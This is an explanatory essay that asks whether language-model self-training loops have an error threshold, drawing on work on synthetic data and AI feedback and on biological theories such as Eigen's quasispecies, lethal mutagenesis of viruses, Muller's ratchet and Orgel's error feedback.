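# Error thresholds in self-training: when learning from its own output makes a model worse

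## What is a self-training loop, and what would an error threshold for one be?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to continuations of a text and generates text by sampling from them. Developers first fit it to a large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to follow instructions, reason and use tools (post-training). People used to write nearly all the material for both stages, but models now generate much of it. In a self-training loop, each new version of a model is trained on the previous version's outputs, or on an AI system's scores of those outputs.

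Some loops of this kind have improved models and others have ruined them. A natural guess is that each round removes more errors than it adds if quality is above some minimum, and that errors accumulate otherwise. The chemist Manfred Eigen developed a biological theory of this form for replicating molecules. Its "error threshold" is the copying error rate beyond which selection can no longer preserve a sequence. Whether self-training has anything comparable depends on how the loop works and on what "threshold" means.

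### The four steps, and where error gets in

The steps of a self-training loop are generate, judge, retrain and repeat. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an NVIDIA pipeline that shows the first three. Natural text is scarce in many Indian languages, so the engineers had a model called Gemma-4-31B-it translate English documents into twelve of them. The same model then scored each translation against its source from 0 to 100. Translations scoring at least 75 passed. The model rewrote the others, and the pipeline kept a rewritten version only if it passed a second check. The engineers then used some of the surviving text in training a different model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, so this was a single pass from one model to another. It would have been a self-training loop if they had retrained Gemma on the text and repeated the process with the new Gemma.

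Mistakes enter at the generating step. The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before any judging. Rare outputs can also be lost at this step, because developers draw a finite number of outputs. Something the model produces once in a million draws will usually be missing from a batch of a hundred thousand. Population geneticists call this kind of random loss "drift".

The judge may be a program that runs code against tests, a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer), another AI, a majority vote, or the model itself. Any of them can pass a wrong output or reject a right one, and much depends on this step. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) describes a network, trained to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, that could produce good answers but whose own probabilities did not single them out. When the network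 produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% it reached when it produced a single answer.

A judge's mistakes can also lean in one direction. NVIDIA's engineers warn that a model scoring its own translations may favour them. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The distinction matters more in a loop because noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but every round applies the same bias again.

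Retraining adds errors of its own, even if every accepted example is right. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, repeatedly trained several small networks on their own output and compared them with a known true distribution. None copied exactly. Two sequence generators smoothed, spreading probability onto items absent from their training data. An image generator sharpened, concentrating probability on its most common outputs.

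Then the process repeats. A few percent of bad examples may do little harm in one round, but the result over many rounds depends on whether each round starts from a better model than the last. If the model judges its own output, retraining also changes the judge.

### The main forms

Loops differ mainly in how outputs are judged. In the simplest form, developers retrain on raw output without a judge. In retraining on filtered output, they keep what the judge accepts and train on it as if a person had written it. Reinforcement learning from AI scores uses the rejected outputs too. The judge scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable relative to low-scoring ones.

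In self-scoring, the reward comes from the model being trained. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort the methods for tasks with checkable answers into two families, those that reward the model's confidence in its answer and those that reward agreement among many attempts at the same problem, usually by majority vote. They contrast both with external rewards, which come from something outside the model's internal state, such as running code. The simplest version of self-scoring appears in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. A model can also grade an answer in words, awarding it points against written criteria.

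### Where AI feedback came from, and how much of it there is

The earliest well-documented large-scale use of AI feedback is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Before it, developers who wanted a less harmful model typically paid people for tens of thousands of comparisons between pairs of answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the comparisons about harm with a list of about ten written principles. First, a model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers to harmful prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next, an AI chose the better of two answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on those choices. That preference model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

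Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark graded by GPT-4. The model's own grades also came to agree more closely with human rankings. But the gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement in grading to level off in practice.

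Training on model-generated data was an experiment in 2022 and is now routine, partly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one and more than ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent. Exact figures for how much training data is synthetic are harder to find, and the best come from developers who publish their data. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the data for that model's alignment, the part of post-training that shapes how it responds to users, was synthetic. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) gives no overall percentage but labels as synthetic almost every post-training dataset it lists. Synthetic data is also becoming more common in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports generating about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (word fragments) to pretrain a family of six open models. Humans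 remain more involved in producing preference data, which Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat as a competitive advantage.

These figures overstate how much self-training goes on. Much of the synthetic data comes from a different and often stronger model (distillation), so its errors don't feed back into the model that made them. But a frontier laboratory has no stronger model to copy. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output. In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model attempts tasks in five domains, a verifier scores the outcomes, and training favours the attempts that succeeded.

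### One round of arithmetic

Two numbers describe a judge that either accepts or rejects each output. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are right, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. It accepts 54 right outputs and 12 wrong ones, so the accepted batch is 54/66, or 82%, right. A judge that accepts half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones keeps 30 right and 20 wrong, so it discards half the data and the batch is still 60% right.

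| TPR | FPR | Right outputs accepted (of 60) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 40) | Share of accepted batch that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 30% | 10% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 18 | 36 | 33% |

The judge in the second row rejects most of the good work, so it keeps only a third as much data as the judge in the first row, but the purity is the same. For a given error rate, purity depends only on the selection ratio s, which is TPR divided by FPR and equals 3 in both rows. (Work on reinforcement learning often uses the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's index.) A ratio below 1, as in the last row, makes the batch worse than it would be without a judge.

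The 82% is the accuracy of the accepted batch. The next model's accuracy may differ, because retraining introduces its own errors and the next round's problems may be harder.

### What "threshold" can mean

"Threshold" sometimes refers to a tipping point, where the direction of change reverses. Feng and colleagues prove that one exists for a classifier that chooses between two labels and retrains on unlimited filtered data. If the error rate in the labels before filtering is below the tipping point, the retrained classifier becomes perfectly accurate. Above it, accuracy falls to zero because the classifier learns the labels backwards. For the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the tipping point is an error rate of 75%, above which it accepts more wrong labels than right ones. At an error rate of 80%, the same judge would still raise the share of right labels from 20% to 43%, but the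 classifier would fail because most of its training labels would still be wrong. The jump is this abrupt because the data are unlimited and there is only one way to be wrong with two labels, whereas open-ended text can be wrong in many ways.

In other cases, the threshold is a point someone picks on a smooth curve. Gilestro calculates how much diversity survives when each round of training on model output also includes some verified real data from outside the loop. As long as real examples are a minority, one per round preserves about two thirds of the source's diversity and ten preserve 95%. The loop doesn't switch from collapsing to safe at any particular value, so the "minimum" amount of real data depends on how much diversity someone wants to keep. NVIDIA's pass mark of 75 also looks like a chosen point, since there is no obvious reason why a translation scoring 74 should do damage that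 one scoring 75 does not.

A threshold can also be a condition that the starting model meets or fails before the first round. He and colleagues argue that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement all lead to sharpening, which concentrates probability on the answers the model already favours. This helps if the model's initial confidence is higher when it is right, and does harm if it is not. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Lambert puts a much rougher threshold at models of GPT-4's class. He says synthetic data worked in post-training only once they arrived, and that Llama 2 was not reliable enough to generate or supervise it. Yet Yuan and colleagues improved Llama 2 through self-training, after fine-tuning it on a few thousand human-written and human-ranked examples.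 Lambert's threshold is therefore loose at best, and it probably shifts with the task and with the human data a loop starts from.

### What can get worse

A self-training loop can reduce a model's diversity as well as its accuracy, the share of outputs that are right. Diversity is the range of different outputs that a model produces, and Gilestro measures it as the probability that two independent draws differ. It can fall while accuracy rises. For example, if a judge accepts only one style of correct proof, training on the accepted proofs will raise accuracy and reduce diversity in the same round. *K2-Horizon* reports that its smallest model lost diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training caused "entropy collapse", in which a model's probability becomes concentrated on a few continuations, and the team responded by alternating mathematics with coding.

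Measures of overall diversity barely reflect rare knowledge, such as an obscure fact or a seldom-used skill. In Gilestro's model, ten real examples per round preserve 95% of diversity, but an item that makes up one in ten thousand of the real data has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing among those ten. A loop could therefore maintain its diversity score and do well on tests of common questions while losing one obscure fact after another.

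Lambert calls the fear of such decline "an outdated worry". He argues that collapse mostly happens in loops that train a single model on its own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strongly. He may well be right about current practice, but his argument leaves open how strong the filter has to be, how much human data is enough, and whether the answers change after ten rounds or a hundred. Is there a minimum quality of output, judging or copying that separates loops that improve a model from loops that make it worse? If so, is it a real tipping point, a cut-off someone chose, or a condition on the starting model? Is it the same for accuracy as for diversity and rare knowledge?

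## Where does the idea of an error threshold come from?

In 1971 Manfred Eigen was working on how life could have started from molecules that copied themselves. Such a molecule is a string of chemical letters (RNA, the usual candidate, has four), and the order of the letters affects how fast it replicates. Early copying was presumably inaccurate, because the enzymes that copy and proofread genes in modern cells did not exist yet. Only natural selection countered the mistakes, since molecules with damaging errors left fewer copies. Eigen wanted to know how long a sequence could be and still survive this inaccurate copying. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) describes his answer as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate.

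### Deriving the threshold

In the simplest version of the model, one "master sequence" replicates σ times as fast as the others, which all replicate at the same, slower rate. The master has L letters, and each has a probability u of being miscopied. The probability of a perfect copy, called the copying fidelity, is Q = (1 − u)^L.

Suppose the master makes up a share x of a very large population whose total size stays fixed. In one generation the masters produce σx copies, of which σQx are perfect, while the other sequences produce 1 − x. If we ignore the tiny chance that a faulty sequence mutates back into the master, the master's share in the next generation is

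x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x).

When the master is rare, the bottom of this fraction is close to 1, so its share changes by a factor of σQ in each generation. It can therefore recover from rarity only if σQ > 1. In other words, the master has to leave more than one perfect copy of itself for each copy that a competitor leaves. If it does, its share settles where x′ = x, which gives

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1).

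If σQ is 1 or less, the share falls towards zero from any starting point. For small u, Q is close to e^(−uL), so the condition σQ > 1 becomes uL < ln σ, or

L < ln σ / u.

Krug's *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution* gives the same expression for the maximum length. The product uL is the average number of errors per copy, and the master sequence persists as long as uL stays below the logarithm of the sequence's advantage.

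A master sequence with 1,000 letters and a tenfold advantage can persist only if its error rate is below about 0.0023 per letter, which is the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) divided by 1,000.

| Error rate per letter (u) | Average errors per copy | Perfect copies (Q) | σQ | Master's equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 61% | 6.1 | 56% |
| 0.0010 | 1.0 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
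| 0.0015 | 1.5 | 22% | 2.2 | 14% |
| 0.0020 | 2.0 | 14% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 0.0025 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.8 | 0% |

A message can survive even when the average copy contains two mistakes, because about one copy in seven is still perfect and the master makes ten copies for each one a competitor makes.

The maximum length grows with the logarithm of the master's advantage, so stronger selection helps little. Raising that advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the maximum length, and halving the error rate has the same effect.

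### The quasispecies, and Eigen's paradox

At an error rate of 0.002, mutants make up 96% of the population in this example. They could not maintain their numbers through their own replication alone, but the master keeps producing more of them. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster later named such a stable population of related sequences a "quasispecies".

Some viruses do seem to live this way. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit specimen of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, and grew its descendants under the same conditions as before. The descendants' fitness fell back to the level of the culture that the specimen came from. Burch and Chao had probably picked out a rare, nearly error-free member of the cloud, and its descendants then accumulated the usual load of mutations.

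The length limit creates a problem for the origin of life, known as Eigen's paradox. A common estimate is that a molecule copying itself without enzymes could maintain only about 100 letters. That corresponds to an error rate of 2.3% per letter if the molecule has a tenfold advantage over its mutants. An enzyme that made copying more accurate would take far more than 100 letters to encode, so a genome long enough to encode the enzyme could not be maintained without it.

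Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005) made the paradox less severe. Using data on real RNA enzymes, they found that many changes to the molecules' letters leave their function intact. They estimated that an organism made of such molecules could maintain 7,000 to 8,000 letters at an error rate of one in a thousand. That might be enough for some simple copying machinery, but it still leaves unexplained how early molecules came to copy that accurately.

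### Why physicists call it a phase transition

The physicist Ira Leuthäusser showed that Eigen's equations have the same form as the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which tiny magnets on a grid each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. For sequences written in a two-letter alphabet, each row of the grid is a sequence and the next row is its copy one generation later. Accurate copying makes each letter match the one in the same position in the previous row, as magnetic forces align neighbouring magnets. Mutation acts like heat, and a population loses its resemblance to the master sequence above a critical error rate, much as a magnet loses its overall direction above a critical temperature.

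In the table above, the master's share declines smoothly to zero, with no sudden jump. Franz and Peliti, in *Error threshold in simple landscapes*, explain that whether there is a jump depends on what one measures. Just below the threshold, almost no sequence is a perfect copy of the master, but nearly every sequence is a recent descendant of one and differs from it by only a few letters. Just above the threshold, the population spreads over all possible sequences, and with a two-letter alphabet a typical sequence matches the master at only half its positions, as it would by chance. The average resemblance to the master therefore drops suddenly at the threshold.

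The jump exists only for infinitely long sequences, and only if the average number of errors per copy stays fixed as the length grows. When Franz and Peliti solved the equations numerically for lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80, the curve became steeper with each increase. A real genome has finite length, so it would show a steep but continuous change.

### What the result depends on

The derivation assumed that one sequence is best and that all the others are equally bad. Biologists describe such assumptions as a "fitness landscape", in which height stands for the replication rate and distance for the number of letters that differ between two sequences. Eigen's landscape is a single peak on a flat plain. Wilke complains that theorists have studied this one landscape so heavily that many people mistake its properties for general predictions.

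A gentler landscape may have no error threshold. Suppose each additional error reduces the replication rate by the same percentage (a "multiplicative" landscape). A sequence with ten errors still replicates faster than one with eleven, so selection keeps acting however far the population has moved from the best sequence. As the mutation rate rises, the typical number of errors increases without a sudden jump. On the single-peak landscape, however, a sequence with one error replicates no faster than one with five hundred, so selection can't keep the population near the peak once the master sequence is lost.

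Biologists have disagreed about how lethal mutations affect the error threshold. Wilke argued that no threshold can exist if some mutants are dead, citing a proof by Wagner and Krall. Intuitively, dead mutants do not compete with the master, so a few masters always remain in an infinite population of fixed size. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) replied in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* that the proof covers only genotypes arranged in a chain, where each can mutate only into its neighbours. Real sequences can change at any position, and at several at once. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg scattered lethal genotypes at random through the space of sequences, a high proportion of them created a threshold in the multiplicative landscape, which had none without them.

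The algebra of the single-peak case also favours Takeuchi and Hogeweg.

If 60% of mutants survive, a master sequence with a tenfold advantage can persist at up to about 2.8 errors per copy, compared with 2.3 if all mutants survive. Lethal mutations raise the threshold because they weaken the competition, but the threshold disappears only if every mutation is lethal.

Neutral mutations, which change a letter without affecting how well the sequence works, also raise the limit. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) gives a formula for this case. When error rates are small, the formula in effect counts only the harmful errors, so if half of all changes are neutral, the maximum length doubles. The population can then keep the function but lose the original sequence, as it moves among other sequences that work just as well.

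Back mutation, which turns a faulty sequence into the master again, removes the strict threshold. Bull and colleagues show that with any back mutation, the master never completely disappears. This hardly matters for long genomes, because a random mutation is very unlikely to hit the one wrong letter and restore it, so the master survives only as a trace. But frequent back mutation noticeably blurs the transition.

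Because of these complications, biologists define the threshold in several ways. Some use the term for the loss of the best sequence, others for the point where the population scatters, and others for a sharp change in average fitness. All three happen at the same error rate on Eigen's single-peak landscape, but Tejero and colleagues point out that they may not on other landscapes.

### Survival of the flattest

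A master leaves σQ masters for each copy a competitor leaves, and this number falls as copying gets worse. A mutant on the flat plain loses nothing from further mutation, because its faulty copies are other mutants that replicate equally well. The two groups are equally successful at the threshold, and beyond it selection favours the mutants. This derivation supports Tejero and colleagues, who argue that the threshold is wrongly described as the point where mutation overwhelms selection, although that description is common.

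The same thing can happen between two well-adapted types. If one sits on a high, narrow peak and the other on a lower, broader one, the first wins when copying is accurate. When copying is poor, most of the first type's offspring fall off the peak, and the second type wins because most of its offspring still work. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

Tejero and colleagues model two populations that compete but cannot mutate into each other. In population A, the best type replicates at a rate of 10 and its mutants at 6. In population B, the rates are 8 and 5, but mutations damage B's best type only about half as often. The table uses their formula to show how fast each type produces offspring of its own type at three error rates.

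| Error rate per letter | A's best type | A's mutants | B's best type | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | A's best type |
| 3.5% | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 | B's best type |
| 5% | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | A's mutants |

As the error rate rises, population A loses to B and then wins again, but only after A's best type has disappeared. A's mutants win because further mutation does not harm them.

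A landscape can also have several successive thresholds. Bull and colleagues calculate an example with 40 sites, in which fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate. When the mutation rate rises far enough, the population shifts from the perfect genotype to a step with 5 to 14 mutations. It skips the fitter step with 1 to 4 mutations because that step is too narrow to hold it. At an even higher rate, it drops to a step with 15 to 31 mutations.

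The evidence for survival of the flattest comes mostly from simulations. Comas and colleagues used digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. At high mutation rates, the flatter strain consistently beat the fitter one, even in populations of only 250. Wilke wrote in 2005 that no experiment had clearly demonstrated such effects in RNA viruses.

### Do mutagenic drugs push viruses over the threshold?

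RNA viruses are an obvious place to look for Eigen's threshold because they make so many copying errors, about one for every 1,000 to 100,000 letters according to *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*. If they are already near the threshold, a drug that slightly increases their error rate might destroy them. John Holland and colleagues first tested the idea on poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus and found that both tolerated very little extra mutation. Lawrence Loeb, James Mullins and colleagues later impaired HIV in cell culture with a mutagen and coined the term "lethal mutagenesis".

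The best-known experiment is by Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), who used the antiviral drug ribavirin. Ribavirin resembles one of the building blocks of RNA, and a virus can insert it into a new genome by mistake. It pairs with either of two letters, so the next round of copying often introduces an error. In cells infected with poliovirus, the highest dose increased mutations in the viral RNA 9.7-fold, to about 15 in a genome of some 7,400 letters, and the RNA lost 99.3% of its infectivity. virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* gives intermediate values read from the paper's graph, with about 30% of normal infectivity left at two mutations per genome and almost none at seven.

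Later work supported the idea that ribavirin harms poliovirus mainly by causing mutations. When researchers grew the virus in increasing concentrations of the drug, a resistant strain emerged with a single change in its copying enzyme. The altered enzyme made fewer errors even without the drug. More accurate copying would probably not protect the virus if ribavirin harmed it mainly in some other way.

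Extra mutations can ruin poliovirus. Crotty and colleagues presented this as a direct demonstration of error catastrophe, the name for what happens beyond Eigen's threshold. But their measurements fit a simpler explanation, in which single lethal mutations kill most genomes and no competition between a master and its mutants is needed. *Replicative Homeostasis III* cites an estimate that about 40% of random single mutations are lethal to RNA viruses. The highest dose added roughly 13 mutations per genome. By a rough calculation, if these fell at random and each had a 40% chance of being lethal, about 0.5% of genomes would survive, close to the 0.7% of infectivity that remained.

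Bull and colleagues distinguish an error threshold, which depends on how well one genotype replicates relative to others, from an extinction threshold, which depends on absolute numbers. A population dies out when even its best genotype leaves fewer than one accurate copy of itself. If that genotype produces R offspring that would go on to reproduce if copied perfectly, and Q is the fraction copied without error, the limit is RQ = 1, or about ln R errors per copy. This looks like Eigen's formula, but R is a number of offspring, while Eigen's σ is a ratio of replication rates.

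As the error rate rises, a population can reach either limit first. A master sequence with a tenfold advantage over its mutants would cross Eigen's threshold at 2.3 errors per copy. If the master leaves only three offspring, the population dies out at 1.1 errors per copy, before it reaches that threshold. If the master leaves 100, its mutants leave ten each, and the population survives when they displace it at 2.3 errors per copy. Eigen's standard model cannot represent extinction because it holds the population size constant.

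Summers and Litwin raised a related objection. They doubted that defective viral genomes keep replicating well enough to crowd out the good ones, as an error catastrophe requires. Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007) then proposed a general theory of lethal mutagenesis that treats it as a decline in population size, without relying on Eigen's threshold. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* derives a critical mutation rate of the same kind. When lethal mutations cause most of the damage, this rate equals the growth rate of the best genotype divided by the share of mutations that are lethal, and it does not depend on how fast the competing mutants replicate.

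Other experiments point the same way. Esteban Domingo, Pedro Lowenstein and colleagues eliminated two further viruses with mutagens, and found that extinction was more likely when the virus was scarce or already unfit. That makes sense if the virus is failing to replace itself. It is harder to explain with Eigen's threshold, whose position depends only weakly on population size. (Small populations also face a separate danger from chance losses, which is the subject of the next section.)

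Ribavirin's success in patients is weaker evidence for either theory. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* lists several other ways the drug may work, including depleting a building block of RNA and altering the immune response.

This dispute is partly about terminology, since many virologists still use "error catastrophe" whenever a virus dies of too many mutations. But the two theories also differ on what can rescue a virus. If the danger is displacement by competitors on flatter fitness peaks, the population survives in a less fit form. If the danger is extinction, robustness helps only by letting more offspring survive. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) modelled the second case in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* and concluded that evolving greater robustness is unlikely to raise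 the lethal mutation rate by much.

Mutagens can drive RNA viruses extinct, but the virus experiments do not show a population crossing Eigen's threshold. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had demonstrated such a crossing in any system. They thought the best chance of doing so was with RNA molecules evolving in a test tube. An RNA molecule can do some jobs with either a long pattern of essential letters or a short one, and mutations are less likely to hit the short one. If the long pattern works slightly better, it should win when copying is accurate and lose to the short one above some error rate, even though both could still sustain themselves.

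## What happens when the population is small or the copying machinery itself decays?

Eigen's model describes an infinite population whose copying accuracy never changes. In a finite population, the best genotype can die out by chance, even if copying is accurate enough to preserve it on average. Accuracy can also deteriorate, because cells make mistakes when building their own copying machinery. Biologists developed a separate theory for each problem.

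### Muller's ratchet

In 1964, the geneticist Hermann Muller described how bad luck can harm an asexual population. A simple model of this danger has N individuals. Each newborn acquires an average of U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s_d. The model ignores back mutation, so offspring always carry at least as many mutations as their parent.

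In every generation, mutation raises the average number of mutations per individual. Selection lowers it, because the individuals with the fewest mutations leave the most offspring. In a very large population, these effects balance when the average individual carries U/s_d mutations. The numbers then follow a Poisson distribution, in which a fraction e^(−U/s_d) of individuals carry no mutations at all. The expected size of this least-mutated class is therefore

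N·e^(−U/s_d).

Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, simulated populations with N = 10,000, U = 0.04 and s_d = 0.01. The average individual carries four mutations, and about 183 individuals carry none. That number drifts because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. If it reaches zero, every survivor and all of their descendants will have at least one mutation. The best remaining class is then the one with a single mutation, which settles at about 183 individuals until it also dies out by chance.

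Each such loss is a "click" of the ratchet, and here it lowers the population's fitness by 1%. The ratchet clicked at least once within 2,000 generations in 942 of the 1,000 simulations.

The ratchet eventually clicks in any finite population with harmful mutations, however accurate its copying, but the wait can be extremely long. Nobody has found an exact formula for the ratchet's speed, but Heinzel and colleagues' results suggest that it depends mainly on the expected size of the least-mutated class multiplied by s_d. Clicks become rare when this product is well above 1.

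| N | U | s_d | Expected size of least-mutated class | Size × s_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 183 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1,832 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1,353 | 27 |

Doubling the mutation rate shrinks the class from 183 individuals to about three, and the population would have to be 55 times larger to make up for it. The class grows if each mutation does twice as much harm, because selection removes damaging mutations faster than mild ones.

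This model uses the multiplicative landscape, on which an infinite population has no error threshold. A finite population can therefore lose its best genotypes one after another in conditions where Eigen's theory predicts no collapse.

Biologists have observed the ratchet's effects in laboratory experiments on RNA molecules, RNA viruses, bacteria and yeast, according to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* (2008). They also use the ratchet to explain why the Y chromosome, most of which does not recombine, has degenerated, and why few asexual lineages are ancient.

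### Mutational meltdown

Muller's model keeps the population at N no matter how unfit its members become. Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel (1990), and then Lynch and colleagues (1993), asked what happens if the population shrinks as its fitness falls.

Suppose an individual without mutations leaves two offspring on average, and the habitat has room for 10,000 individuals. With the same U and s_d as before, for about the first 65 clicks the population produces more young than the habitat can hold, so its size hardly changes. After that, the average individual leaves fewer than one offspring and the population starts to shrink. A population of 1,000 has on average only 18 individuals in its least-mutated class, and a population of 100 has two. The ratchet therefore speeds up, which lowers fitness and shrinks the population further. This feedback is called mutational meltdown, and it ends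 in extinction.

Small sexual populations can melt down too, because selection in them is weak. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (Mawass, Matheson and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for the probability that a new mutation spreads to every member of a population. Under this formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% per copy is 90% as likely to spread as one with no effect in a population of 100, 31% as likely in a population of 1,000, and less than 0.1% as likely in a population of 5,000.

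Meltdown depends on chance losses, so it can happen at a much lower mutation rate than Eigen's threshold. It leaves no survivors, whereas mutants may live on beyond that threshold. A population may replace itself comfortably for thousands of generations before meltdown makes it shrink. This delay matters for mutagenic drugs, and Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, calculate how long a virus with a raised mutation rate would take to die out.

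It is harder to show that meltdown caused an extinction in the laboratory than to show the ratchet's milder effects. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* (2010) describes an experiment that repeatedly reduced populations of a single-celled organism to very small numbers. An average of 1.25 lines died out at each reduction, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 in similar experiments on yeast and bacteria. The pattern looked like a meltdown, but the researchers doubted that ordinary mutations could have acted so quickly. They suspected that cells were also gaining and losing whole chromosomes, which happens when this organism divides.

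### What stops the decay

Recombination can rebuild a class that the ratchet has destroyed. If two parents carry harmful mutations in different places, some of their offspring may inherit neither. A small amount of recombination is often enough. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* (2019) models 1,000 plants with about 1.1 harmful mutations per genome per generation. Without recombination, the ratchet would click once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula and the harm per mutation. A recombination rate of 6% restored the least-mutated class within one generation cycle.

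Incoming material can help even if it is worse on average. Bacteria can take up DNA from dead cells, which tends to contain more harmful mutations than the DNA of living ones. In the simulations in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, this uptake still stopped the ratchet if it happened often enough, and larger populations needed less of it. Selection presumably preserved the few cells that had received a good copy of a damaged gene.

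Beneficial mutations can also offset the damage if the population is large enough. Mawass and colleagues calculate that when harmful mutations are 100 times as common as beneficial ones, a population needs about 3,700 individuals to gain as much fitness as it loses. This critical size is a tipping point in population size instead of error rate, because a smaller population loses fitness overall, which makes it shrink further.

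A shrinking population also produces fewer beneficial mutations, which Mawass and colleagues call "mutational drought". Near the critical size, drought does 85% as much damage as the faster accumulation of harmful mutations. If a changing environment reduces the population's fitness by 10% over about 6,000 generations, the critical size rises to about 4,700 and drought becomes the larger problem. These sizes depend on the assumed effects of mutations, and they rise by about a quarter in simulations where mutations can interfere with one another's spread.

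Better copying would slow the ratchet, but small populations have trouble evolving it. In 2010 Lynch proposed that a "drift barrier" limits how low selection can push a mutation rate. In an asexual population, harmful mutations reduce average fitness by roughly a fraction U. Halving U from 0.04 therefore raises fitness by about 2%, and each further halving gains about half as much as the last. Once the gain falls below about 1/N, chance outweighs selection and accuracy stops improving. By this rough calculation, a population of 10,000 reaches the barrier at the ninth halving and a population of a million at the sixteenth.

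A small population would then have both a higher mutation rate and weaker selection against the mutations. But population size does not predict the rate of every kind of copying error. In 2016 Traverse and Ochman measured mistakes in copying DNA into RNA and found nearly equal rates in *E. coli* and in two bacteria that live inside host cells and have much smaller populations.

### Orgel's feedback

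The drift barrier concerns the genes for the copying machinery, but in 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that the machinery could deteriorate even if its genes remained intact. Cells make proteins by translation, in which enzymes attach amino acids to carrier molecules and ribosomes join the amino acids in the order a gene specifies. These enzymes and many parts of the ribosome are themselves proteins, so errors in them can cause errors in their replacements.

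Translation, the reading of a gene's message at the ribosome, is much less accurate than DNA replication. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* (2022) gives average error rates of about one in 10,000 for translation and one in 100 million for DNA replication.

Orgel's theory, in its corrected form, is a recursion:

error(t+1) = a + b·error(t)

Here a is the error rate of flawless machinery, and b measures how strongly errors in the current machinery raise the error rate of its replacement. In the table, a and the starting error rate are both 1 per 10,000.

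| b | Errors per 10,000 after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 11 | 21 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 21 | 171 | 9,974 | no limit |

If b is below 1, the influence of past errors fades, and the error rate settles at a/(1 − b). With b = 0.5, this is 2 per 10,000 from any starting point, so the cell would recover from a temporary burst of errors. With b = 1.5, each error causes more than one error in the next round, and nearly every amino acid would be wrong after 20 rounds, though a real cell would die long before then. Errors can become a burden even below the threshold of b = 1. At b = 0.9, the machinery eventually makes ten times as many errors as flawless machinery would.

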